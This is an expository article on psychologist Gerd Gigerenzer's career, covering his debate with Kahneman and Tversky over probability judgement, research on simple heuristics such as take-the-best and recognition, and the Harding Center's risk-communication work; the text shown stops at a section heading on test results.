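# Gerd Gigerenzer: his career, his research on judgement and risk, and how he came to write about AI

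## Who is Gerd Gigerenzer, and how did he come to dispute that people reason badly about probability?

Gerd Gigerenzer (born 3 September 1947 in Wallersdorf, Bavaria) is a German psychologist who studies how people decide when they cannot know all the options and odds. He directs the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam, which teaches people to understand statistics about risk. He is also director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he led a research group from 1997 to 2017. From January 2024 he was a vice-president of the European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research. The council announced in *Six new members of the ERC Scientific Council and three new Vice Presidents* (2025) that the economist Torsten Persson would replace him as vice-president for the social sciences and humanities on 1 January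 2026. Gigerenzer left its governing council at the same time. The Max Planck Institute's page *Gerd Gigerenzer* still lists the vice-presidency with no end date.

Among psychologists, Gigerenzer is best known for his long quarrel with the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probabilities and quantities with a handful of heuristics, rules of thumb that use a little information and ignore the rest. Someone guessing how common suicide is in a town may go by how easily cases come to mind, a heuristic they called availability. Someone guessing a stranger's job may go by how closely the stranger resembles the typical lawyer or engineer, which they called representativeness. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, describe these heuristics as often useful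 but prone to characteristic errors. They studied the errors partly to learn how judgement works, as vision researchers study optical illusions.

One of the errors concerns base rates, or how common something is in a population before anyone considers a test or a clue. In a problem from 1980, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% belong to the Green company and 15% to the Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and in tests the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. When people are asked how probable it is that the cab was Blue, their median answer is 80%. But if the witness saw 100 cabs in the city's proportions, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue, so only 12 of his 29 "Blue" reports (41%) would be right. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people who answer 80% neglect the base rate.

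Gigerenzer came to doubt many of the findings that people reason badly about probability, because he thought the experimenters' own view of probability was too simple. He had learned this from statisticians and historians.

### Munich and Bielefeld

Gigerenzer entered the University of Munich (LMU) in 1969 and paid for his studies by playing jazz. By the time he had his doctorate, he earned much more from music than he would have as an assistant professor, and nobody could tell him whether he would ever get a professorship. He chose the university anyway. He still uses this choice to explain the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which is central to much of his later work. Under risk, people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, as in a lottery, and can calculate the best bet. Under uncertainty, they don't know some of these, as when they decide whom to trust or how to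 invest. In *I took the plunge and chose the risky option*, an interview with Workman (2015), he calls it an illusion that logic, probability theory or models of rational choice can define a good decision under uncertainty.

Gigerenzer received his degree in psychology in 1974, his doctorate in 1977 and his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 1982. At Munich, doctoral candidates had to pass oral examinations in two outside subjects. Nearly all his fellow students chose psychiatry and education, but Gigerenzer chose education and statistics, which he studied in the mathematics department. In *How I Got Started*, he recalls that he had already tutored other students for many semesters in what he took to be statistical method, which was rejecting the hypothesis of "no effect" at the 5% level. He learned how much of this was ritual during his three years among statisticians.

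In 1982–83 he joined a research group at the Center for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld, where historians, physicists, biologists, economists and statisticians spent a year studying how ideas of probability had changed science. There he met the historian of science Lorraine Daston, whom he later married. In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors from paint bombs* (2025), an interview with his old university, LMU, he credits her with teaching him to value the history of science and to ask why researchers use the methods they use. Three books came out of this period: *The Probabilistic Revolution* (1987), a collection he helped edit; *Cognition as Intuitive Statistics* (1987), with David Murray; and *The Empire of Chance* (1989), with Daston and four others.

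He brought to his own experiments an idea from Bielefeld, that probability has several meanings. The chance of throwing a six, for example, can mean a relative frequency, which one finds by throwing the die many times and counting. It can also mean a propensity, a physical tendency built into the die, or a degree of belief, which shows in how much someone would bet. The choice matters because a strict frequentist, who accepts only the first meaning, will not assign a probability to a single event. During the Bielefeld year, Kahneman, Tversky and Paul Slovic published *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the standard collection of heuristics-and-biases research. Gigerenzer read it and noticed that some of the experimenters asked people for a degree of belief in one event and then marked the answer against a frequency.

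Gigerenzer became a professor at Konstanz in 1984, spent 1989–90 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, then moved to Salzburg in 1990 and the University of Chicago in 1992.

### Statistics as a theory of the mind

At Stanford he wrote *From Tools to Theories* (Gigerenzer, 1991), a paper on where psychological theories come from. He argued that the methods scientists use to test theories are also a source of new ones. Once researchers use a tool every day, they draw on it to picture what they study, and colleagues who use the same tool readily accept that picture.

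His main example was statistical inference, the methods for deciding from a sample whether an effect is real. American experimental psychologists adopted these methods between about 1940 and 1955, by which time more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals relied on them. Soon afterwards, psychologists began to propose that the mind itself does statistics. Since the nineteenth century, they had held that people hear a faint tone when it crosses a threshold. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed instead that the brain decides between two hypotheses, noise alone or noise plus a signal, and sets its cut-off according to how serious a miss or a false alarm would be. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had devised the same procedure for statisticians. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find the causes of events by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance,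 a technique that about 70% of experimental articles then used.

Gigerenzer checked the argument against two earlier cases. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik at Berkeley was already comparing the perceiver to a statistician, but one who calculated correlations, which experimental psychologists looked down on (one of them, Ernest Hilgard, called correlation "an instrument of the devil"). Few people adopted the comparison until the 1960s. Louis Thurstone had published a model in 1927 with the same mathematics as Tanner and Swets's, but it never occurred to him to describe it in terms of a statistician weighing two kinds of error. Two cases are a weak test, and Gigerenzer claimed only to explain one group of theories from the preceding three or four decades. Where a theory came from also doesn't determine whether it is true.

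The history also led him to look for assumptions that psychologists had adopted along with the tools. Their textbooks blended the doctrines of Ronald Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson, who had never agreed, and presented the mixture as the one logic of inference. Gigerenzer found the same confidence in a single right answer among the researchers who ran the heuristics-and-biases experiments. The 41% in the cab problem is correct if one starts from the share of Blue cabs in the city, but starting from even odds between the two companies gives 80%. Neyman and Pearson's theory gives anything between 28% and 82%, depending on how the witness's caution changed between the night of the accident and the court's test.

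This weakens the case for judging people's answers against 41%. But the people who answered 80% may not have started from even odds. They may have simply repeated the witness's success rate, which is also 80%.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave the paper its prize for behavioural science research in 1991. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the German national academy, Leopoldina, in *Professor Dr Gerd Gigerenzer*, both give that year. Some online biographies say 2008, which is impossible because Decision Science News had already mentioned the prize in *Gerd Gigerenzer* (2004). Gigerenzer has continued to use the idea and, in *How to Explain Behavior?*, also applies it to the computer.

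### Confidence in one answer, and a count of fifty

Gigerenzer tested his view of probability in the laboratory by studying the overconfidence effect. Psychologists had asked people questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" and then asked how sure they were of each answer. Their average confidence was higher than the percentage of answers they got right, and neither warnings nor rewards seemed to reduce the gap.

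Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, offered an explanation. Suppose someone does not know whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger. They look for a clue that goes with size, for instance whether a city has a football team in the top national league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, when one city in a pair had such a team and the other did not, the one with the team was larger 91% of the time. If both cities lack a team, the person tries the next clue. As soon as a clue separates the two, they answer by it and give its reliability as their confidence. (Gigerenzer later built the heuristic take-the-best on this procedure.)

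On this account, confidence should match accuracy as long as the questions are a fair sample of the cities people know. Quiz-setters instead prefer questions on which good clues mislead, such as whether New York or Rome is further north, which almost everyone gets wrong. But when people are asked how many of the last 50 questions they got right, they think of earlier quizzes, which they know are tricky. So the same person should be overconfident about single answers and accurate about the total.

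To test this, Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 80 students at Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 West German cities at random and asked about all 300 possible pairs. The students rated their confidence after each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right.

| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Estimate of number correct, out of 50 |
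|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, as in ordinary quizzes | 52.9% | 66.7% | about 1 too low |
| Pairs from a random draw of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | about 9 too low |

On the general-knowledge questions, the students' confidence was almost 14 percentage points higher than their accuracy, but their estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were nearly right. On the questions about randomly chosen cities, the overconfidence disappeared. Telling half of the students about the effect beforehand made no difference. A second experiment with 97 new students had similar results, even though the experimenters this time explained that X% of the answers marked "X% sure" should be correct.

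Gigerenzer later wrote that overconfidence "magically disappeared" once he asked for frequencies, and that the estimates were as accurate as they could be. That is fair for the general-knowledge questions, but on the city questions the students underestimated their number of correct answers by nine out of fifty. The theory had predicted an underestimate, since the students expected the usual tricky quiz, but the error means that asking for frequencies does not make people accurate in general. When the team picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that the selection of questions, not the subject matter, had caused the effect. The result fits just as well with the view that people are overconfident about hard questions, however the questions are chosen.

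### Linda and the exchange of 1996

The same year, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) concluded much more broadly that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. He included overconfidence, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman had made famous with a character called Linda. She is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

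Gigerenzer objected that the question is about a single woman, and frequentists don't assign probabilities to single cases, so they would see no fallacy. He also cited a 1988 experiment in which Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Few people made the mistake when asked this way.

Kahneman and Tversky replied angrily in *Psychological Review* in 1996, the year Tversky died. They accused Gigerenzer of refuting a caricature. Only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, from 1974, involved probabilities of single events. They had also found, years before Fiedler, that people make fewer errors when they answer in counts. In 1983 they had asked people how many of the 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When people answered in percentages,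 65% of them put the second figure above the first. When they answered in numbers of men, 25% did, and only 11% did when the order of the questions was also reversed. Kahneman and Tversky thought counts help because they make it easy to see that one group is part of the other.

If so, counts should help only people who see both groups together. They tested this at Stanford by describing 1,000 women like Linda. Some students estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 64% of them put the second number no higher than the first. Other students estimated only one of the two, and typically answered 13 to 20 for bank tellers or more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the error occurs only with single-event probabilities, because all the students were estimating counts.

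Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer on base rates with his own data. In a 1988 study, he and two colleagues had let participants draw personality descriptions at random, and he reported that base-rate neglect then disappears. But the participants' judgements still missed the correct values by between 6.6% and 15.5%, always towards resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the evidence that people generally give base rates too little weight but do not ignore them, a milder claim than the word "neglect" suggests. Other researchers had also drawn questions at random, and they found plenty of overconfidence when the questions were somewhat harder than those at Konstanz.

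Kahneman and Tversky objected most strongly to the argument about single events. They wrote that one may doubt that a particular person's death has a numerical probability and still see that this person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most of their participants had even preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather than that she was a bank teller, although the first bet can win only if the second does too. Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument here, because a theory of probability that permits this choice is too permissive to be much use as a guide to reasoning.

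In his reply in the same journal, "On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics", Gigerenzer argued that the norms were narrow because experimenters applied a rule of logic or probability without regard to what a problem was about or how people understood it. He called the heuristics vague because a label such as "representativeness" does not specify a mental process, and one can fit it to almost any result afterwards. He added that psychologists needed models that predict when and why the illusions disappear, and that how often they disappear was not the real issue. Kahneman and Tversky answered the charge of vagueness by saying that one can measure representativeness by having some people rank occupations by how well a person fits them and others rank the same occupations by probability. The two rankings, they said, come out nearly identical. This shows that judgements of probability follow resemblance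 in such tasks, but it does not meet Gigerenzer's demand for a model that predicts when they will stop doing so.

Later work has settled part of this. In 1999 Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer again posed the Linda problem as a question about 100 people, and Gigerenzer told Workman that the fallacy "more or less" disappeared. Hertwig and Kahneman then ran joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, and published them in 2001. Asking for frequencies did not remove the error by itself. The error disappeared when they also dropped the irrelevant items from the list and used Hertwig's wording, which made the meaning of "and" unambiguous. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about how to interpret this. The form of a question matters a great deal, as both camps had found, but Gigerenzer's stronger claim that frequencies make the illusion vanish does not hold. Researchers still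 disagree about norms, and the survey chapter *Judgment and Decision Making* calls the choice of benchmark "often disputed".

Gigerenzer could try to meet the demand for precise models himself. In 1995 he had left Chicago to become a director at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich, where he had his own research group.

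## What did his Max Planck research group find out about simple rules?

Gigerenzer's Munich group became the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (ABC). It moved with him to Berlin in 1997 and ended when he retired in 2017. He brought together young researchers from different fields to work on one topic. By 2015, he told Workman, there were about 35 of them from about ten disciplines.

Daniel Goldstein studied computer science before taking his doctorate with Gigerenzer at Chicago. He helped to start the centre and now manages research at Microsoft. Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's co-author on the Linda problem, joined in 1995 straight after his doctorate at Konstanz. He later worked at Columbia and Basel, and in 2012 returned to the Berlin institute to direct its Center for Adaptive Rationality. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition*,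 a report on the group's last years, lists others who left for Southampton, Syracuse and the Santa Fe Institute. The Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *ABC World Wide Network* still connects former members.

The group started from an idea of Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. In the 1950s Simon proposed that people looking for, say, a house decide what would be good enough and take the first one that meets this standard, rather than comparing every house on the market. Economists later turned limited search back into a calculation, in which people keep looking until further search would take more time and money than it is worth. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) object that working out this stopping point can take even more knowledge and computation than unlimited search. They wanted rules that a person could follow, with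 steps precise enough to run as a computer program.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced a family of such rules, each of which decides on a single reason. The best known is take-the-best, which grew out of the Konstanz study of confidence. It is a rule for judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people, from yes-or-no clues that a person remembers:

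1. Go through the clues in order of validity, starting with the most reliable.
2. Stop at the first clue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that this clue favours.

If no clue separates the cities, the person guesses. A clue's validity is the proportion of the inferences it allows that are correct. It allows an inference only when one city has the feature and the other does not. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of cities, only one of the two has a top-league football team, and that city is the larger one in 910 of the pairs. The clue's validity is then 0.91, the figure from the Konstanz study.

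Suppose also that being a state capital has a validity of 0.77 and having a university a validity of 0.71. Someone wants to know whether Wiesbaden or Heidelberg is larger. Neither has a football team in the top league, so they go on to the next clue. Wiesbaden is the capital of Hesse and Heidelberg is not a state capital, so they answer Wiesbaden without considering Heidelberg's famous university. They are correct (roughly 280,000 people against 160,000). The same clue would mislead them about Wiesbaden and Bonn, because Bonn is not a state capital but has about 330,000 people. With a validity of 0.77, they should expect to be wrong in 23 of 100 comparisons where only one city is a state capital.

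Take-the-best simplifies in two ways. No number of weaker clues can outweigh a stronger one, and the rule ranks clues without the correction for overlap that a statistician would normally make. If most state capitals have universities, for instance, the university clue adds little once someone knows which cities are capitals.

### The contest of 1999

The standard way to combine clues is multiple regression, which gives each clue the weight that best fits the data and adds up the weighted clues. Gigerenzer and his colleagues expected take-the-best, which is simpler, to be slightly less accurate than regression. When they asked audiences of experienced decision theorists, people usually guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

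They published the results in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), which Gigerenzer and Todd wrote with the rest of the group. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had compared the methods on 20 sets of data, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to pick which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from clues such as writing scores. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. They also included tallying, which counts the clues for and against each option without weighting them, and a method they called Minimalist, which is take-the-best with the clues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

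| Method | Clues used | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on data already seen, but on new data it fell behind both take-the-best and tallying. Take-the-best's lead over regression was a modest three points, and relying on one reason explains only part of it. Tallying uses every clue and still beat regression, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes had found in the 1970s, so estimating the weights seems to cause some of regression's loss of accuracy. Minimalist, which tries the clues in random order, did six points worse than take-the-best, so the order also matters. Todd and Gigerenzer nevertheless wrote that betting on one reason, "even a reason selected at random, can do the trick",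 which is a generous assessment of Minimalist, since it came last.

Some critics thought regression was too weak a comparison. Clare Harries and Mandeep Dhami suggested dropping the clues whose weights were not statistically significant. The group replied that it had tried this in a related test of a heuristic for estimating quantities. Dropping clues made regression much more accurate in only one of ten training sets, and the heuristic still did better.

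In 2003, Nick Chater and three colleagues ran a harder test, again using the German cities. They compared take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods had learned from at most 40% of the cities, but the more complex methods did better with larger samples. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, a member of the group, replied in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) with a re-analysis that Brighton had published in 2006. Chater and his colleagues had tested the methods on all the cities, including those the methods had learned from, which favours methods that fit old data too closely. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. He found that this was the usual result across 20 data sets.

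Brighton's test is fairer because the aim is to predict unseen cases. But only 83 German cities have more than 100,000 people, so even its largest samples were small. The test can't show how take-the-best would do against a method that had learned from thousands of examples.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics:

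total error = bias² + variance + noise

If you fit the same method to many random samples from the same source, its bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the randomness in the data that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits the random quirks of each sample, so its variance is high.

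They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing flexibility to each sample. More flexible curves fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days. They then invented a place where the true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3, and added noise. A degree-2 curve is biased because it can't take the true shape, while a degree-10 curve can and has no bias. The degree-2 curve still predicted better, because the degree-10 curve changed so much from one sample to the next.

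To apply this to take-the-best, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that considers how clues overlap. After choosing each clue, this version recalculates the validity of the remaining ones on the pairs that are still undecided. It fitted known data better than ordinary take-the-best but predicted the sizes of new cities worse. They then built two artificial environments in which they knew the true answers, so they could measure bias and variance separately. Ordinary take-the-best did better in one and worse in the other, and both times nearly all of the difference was in the variance.

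Take-the-best lost in an environment that should have suited it. There, the later clues combined can't outweigh an earlier one, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians in the group had proved that take-the-best has no bias under these conditions, and the 1999 book had listed them among the conditions that favour it. The 2009 result shows that having no bias is not enough to make it the better predictor.

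Gigerenzer uses the term ecological rationality for the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it. The argument about variance implies that simple heuristics should do best in environments where people have few observations and those observations are noisy. This claim is narrower than the slogan "less is more", and Gigerenzer and Brighton caution that using less information does not always help. More information does harm beyond a certain point, which depends on the problem.

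They also give examples from business. Retail managers often assume that they have lost a customer who has bought nothing for nine months, and this rule predicted inactive customers better than a sophisticated statistical model. Harry Markowitz won the Nobel prize in economics for working out how best to divide money among investments, but he divided his own retirement investments equally. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared equal division with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of market data to estimate the next month. Equal division ranked first of the 15 on one measure of returns, second on how little trading it required and fifth on return relative to risk. None of the complex methods consistently earned more, although equal division was not consistently the best either.

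### When knowing less gives more correct answers

The group found the recognition heuristic by accident. Ulrich Hoffrage needed an easy and a hard set of questions for his dissertation, so he asked German students about the sizes of German and American cities. The students did about equally well on both. They had not heard of many of the American cities, but this helped them, because people are more likely to have heard of large cities than small ones. The heuristic is to guess that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't.

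In a well-known demonstration, the researchers asked people whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2008), in *The Recognition Heuristic and the Less-Is-More Effect*, report that 40% of Americans and 90% of Germans correctly chose Detroit. They later gave the American figure as about 60%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When the BBC asked radio listeners the same question in 2009, 65% in New York and 82% in London got it right. The BBC's test was not a controlled study, and a single pair of cities proves little because it is easy to pick a pair for which recognition happens to give the right answer.

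The general argument is mathematical. Take 100 cities, which make 4,950 pairs. Suppose that when someone recognises only one city of a pair, the recognised one is larger 80% of the time. When they recognise both, they must use what else they know, and this gets them 60%. When they recognise neither, they guess and get 50%. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic, and gets 60% right. Someone who recognises 60 gets:

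| Cities recognised in the pair | Number of pairs | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,400 | 80% | 1,920 |
| Both | 1,770 | 60% | 1,062 |
| Neither | 780 | 50% | 390 |
| Total | 4,950 | 68% | 3,372 |

So the person who recognises fewer cities gives more correct answers. This happens whenever recognition is a better guide than further knowledge, assuming the accuracy of each stays the same however many cities someone recognises. Pachur draws attention to that assumption in *Recognition-based inference*. It is a strong one, because a person who has heard of more cities has probably also learned more about each of them. If this extra knowledge raises their accuracy from 60% to 70%, they do better than the person who recognises only 60 cities.

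Recognition can still be a good guide when the effect does not occur. Turkish students who knew little about English football predicted the results of 32 cup matches almost as well as British students did. For the Wimbledon men's tournaments of 2003 and 2005, choosing the player whose name people recognised was at least as accurate as the official rankings. The group also reported that portfolios of well-known companies matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers, but Michael Boyd found the opposite in 2001, after market conditions had changed.

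### Do people use these rules?

Chater had raised another difficulty in a 2000 commentary published with Todd and Gigerenzer's article. Many methods scored almost the same in the contests, so the scores could not show which method people use. Finding that out takes experiments, and these have given mixed results.

In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, people followed the recognition heuristic in about 90% of the cases where it applied. They did so 92% of the time even after learning facts that suggested a recognised city was small. In a similar experiment in 2006, Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth taught German participants which American cities had international airports, and that having one is a strong sign of a large population. When the recognised city had no airport, people chose it 82% of the time, compared with 95% or more in the other conditions. Richter and Späth concluded that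 people combine recognition with what they know.

Gigerenzer and Brighton re-examined the individual results. Nine participants had chosen the recognised city all 32 times, and another eight had done so all but once. The lower average came from a minority who chose it less often. This counters the claim that nobody relies on recognition alone, but it also confirms that some people take other facts into account.

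The evidence on take-the-best is similarly divided. When participants had to pay for each piece of information, Arndt Bröder classified 65% of them as using take-the-best and fewer than 10% as tallying. In 2003, Ben Newell and colleagues found that only a third of participants followed all three of its steps consistently, meaning at least 90% of the time. Gigerenzer and Brighton called this threshold arbitrary and pointed out that participants in Newell's first experiment had followed the three steps in 75%, 80% and 89% of cases. They also objected that Newell's team had not tested whether any other model did better. Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky did compare take-the-best, person by person, with a model that weights and adds the clues, and found that the "vast majority" used take-the-best. Nosofsky had long defended a different theory, which makes this result more persuasive.

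In another experiment, Newell and David Shanks gave people four clues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and 60 rounds in which to learn them. Only three of 16 participants looked at the clues in the right order. Gigerenzer and Brighton replied that even someone with a perfect memory would need at least 100 rounds to tell 0.70 from 0.69. They are right about the experiment, but if the order is so hard to learn in a laboratory, the theory has to explain how people learn it in ordinary life, where they seldom find out whether each guess was correct. The group answers that people can pick up clues from others, and that a rough order is good enough.

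### The adaptive toolbox

Gigerenzer calls the set of heuristics a person or institution can use the adaptive toolbox. Each heuristic has parts that people can exchange: a way to search, a point at which to stop and a way to decide. For example, a player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by fixing their eyes on it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. They will reach the spot where the ball lands without calculating its path. This doesn't work if the ball is still rising, but the player needs to change only the last step and run so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed.

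Richard Cooper, a psychologist at Birkbeck College in London, objected in 2000 that the theory did not say which heuristic people would use when. If an experiment contradicts one heuristic, the theory's defenders can always say that people used another. Cooper thought this made the theory as hard to refute as Kahneman and Tversky's. He also saw a possible regress, since people might need a heuristic to choose a heuristic, and another to choose that one.

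Todd and Gigerenzer replied that the task usually narrows the choice of heuristic, because a rule for comparing two cities doesn't help with estimating a single quantity. If several heuristics remain, people can first try the one that has worked best in the past. They thought the regress was a problem only for someone who insists on finding the best possible heuristic. They also argued that the theory could be refuted, because the recognition heuristic predicts exactly when knowing less should lead to more correct answers, and an experiment can show that prediction to be wrong.

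By 2009 the group could partly explain how people choose a heuristic. What people remember limits which heuristics they can use. A visitor to Wimbledon who has heard of only one of two players can bet on that player. One who has heard of both but knows nothing else can choose the name that comes to mind faster, and one who knows the players' records can use take-the-best. People also learn from feedback which heuristic works, a process that Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto modelled mathematically. They also seem to notice when a heuristic suits the task. In a study by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% relied on recognition to judge the populations of Swiss cities, for which it is a good guide, but only 54% did so to judge how far the cities were from Interlaken, for which it is useless. This answers much of Cooper's objection for the recognition heuristic. For the toolbox as a whole, Gigerenzer and Brighton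 admit that they are "far from a complete understanding" of how people choose.

Chater also questioned how much of the mind such rules could explain. People are often worse than a simple formula at the judgements the group studied, such as medical diagnosis, but much better at everyday tasks such as following a story. He suggested that people may fall back on simple heuristics for the things they are not good at. Todd and Gigerenzer replied that they had never claimed all thinking works this way. They said some tasks do call for long deliberation.

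Gigerenzer's later books applied the toolbox more widely. *Bounded Rationality* (2001), which he edited with the economist Reinhard Selten, covered emotions, imitation and social norms, which can also help people choose without calculation. In *Gut Feelings* (2007), written for general readers, he describes an intuition as a judgement that comes to mind quickly and is strong enough to act on, even though the person can't fully explain it. He argues that heuristics produce such judgements. *The Intelligence of Intuition* (2023) defends intuition as a form of unconscious intelligence that comes from experience, and rejects the idea that it is the opposite of reason.

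There is some evidence that experts can do better without long thought. Experienced golfers putted better with only three seconds than with unlimited time, while novices did not. This shows that deliberation can get in the way of a practised skill, but not that the golfers were using a heuristic. The claim that heuristics lie behind gut feelings in general has much less support than the results of the contests between take-the-best and regression.

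## What is the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, and does its way of explaining risk work?

Gigerenzer thinks that risk literacy, the ability to understand statistics about risks and use them to make decisions, is now as important as reading and writing. He founded the Harding Center to teach it. Unlike the group that studied heuristics, the centre mostly works on how to explain known probabilities, such as those from medical trials, to patients, doctors or judges.

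The Harding Center for Risk Literacy began with Gigerenzer's book *Calculated Risks* (2002), published in Britain as *Reckoning with Risk*. David Harding, who ran the investment company Winton Capital, read it and bought copies for all 200 of his employees. In 2007, over dinner after a lecture in London, he offered Gigerenzer money for a research centre. Gigerenzer recalls that at the opening Harding joked that he owed part of his wealth to the public's ignorance of statistics and wanted to give some of it back. Gigerenzer's CV at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development dates the launch to 2008 and lists the gift from Harding's foundation as 4.175 million euros. The centre's *Founder David Harding* gives the figure as 2.2 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

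The centre opened at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in spring 2009. It moved to the University of Potsdam at the beginning of 2020, after Gigerenzer retired from the institute. It belongs to a health faculty that the university shares with a technical university and Brandenburg Medical School. Gigerenzer is still the director, and the psychologist Felix Rebitschek manages the centre and its research. Harding agreed to fund it for five more years after the move, until about the end of 2024. German ministries have funded individual projects, including RisikoAtlas, which received 1 million euros, according to Rebitschek's profile at the Max Planck Institute.

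### Fact boxes, leaflets and bad statistics

The centre's best-known product is the fact box, a short table that shows what happened to people who had a treatment and to similar people who did not. For example, a fact box on middle ear infections shows how many children out of 100 had a ruptured eardrum with antibiotics and how many had one without them. Others cover vaccines, cancer screening, back pain and tonsil surgery.

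When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the centre drew a football stadium with 10,000 seats and filled them in proportion to the number of people who caught COVID-19, had flu or were in traffic accidents. The University of Potsdam's *Understanding and Deciding* (2020) also describes tables comparing COVID-19 with flu. Out of 1,000 people over 60 who had been in close contact with an infected person, about 2 would die if the infection was flu, and between 8 and 30 if it was COVID-19. The centre gave ranges because little was known about the virus. It later made fact boxes on the vaccines, which the University of Potsdam (2022) presented as help for people who were not against vaccination but waiting for more clarity.

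In 2009 the centre helped a German cancer charity rewrite its leaflets. Since 2012 Gigerenzer has also criticised misleading figures in the news in "Bad Statistic of the Month", a series he started with Thomas Bauer and Walter Krämer. One of his recent examples is Elon Musk's claim that 79% of asylum applicants had gone on holiday to their home countries. Gigerenzer told LMU that the figure came from people who had moved to Sweden over the past 80 years. Rebitschek and his colleague Christoph Wilhelm now study whether AI in healthcare benefits patients, and the German Network for Evidence-Based Medicine awarded them its David Sackett Prize for this work in 2026.

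### How a correct number can mislead

Much of the centre's work is replacing correct numbers with ones that are easier to understand. In the 1990s, British authorities warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, and many women stopped taking the pill. The study behind the warning had found that the number of women with a thrombosis rose from one in 7,000 to two in 7,000. The relative risk had gone up by 100% and the absolute risk by one in 7,000. In the Stats + Stories podcast interview *Reading, Writing and Risk Literacy*, Gigerenzer blames the warning for about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

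Another problem is giving a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. A psychiatrist Gigerenzer knew used to tell patients that they had, say, a 20% chance of a sexual problem from Prozac. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 20% of their sexual encounters. When he said instead that two out of every ten patients had a problem, they understood him and were less worried.

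Gigerenzer taught the same point to about 50 US federal judges in 2004 and 2005, on courses that George Mason University's law school organised. An expert witness may testify that the probability of a chance DNA match is 1 in 100,000, which makes the accused look guilty. But in a city of two million adults, about 20 people would match, so the match alone is weak evidence. The British Court of Appeal has recommended that experts present DNA evidence as frequencies.

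It is harder to notice how survival rates after screening can mislead. Suppose a woman dies of cancer at 72. If doctors find the tumour when she is 69, she does not count as a five-year survivor. If screening finds it when she is 64, she does, even though she dies on the same day. Screening can therefore raise the five-year survival rate without anyone living longer. Many people do not realise this, according to *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier, Kurz-Milcke and colleagues, 2007). The centre uses death rates instead of survival rates.

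### One test result in two formats

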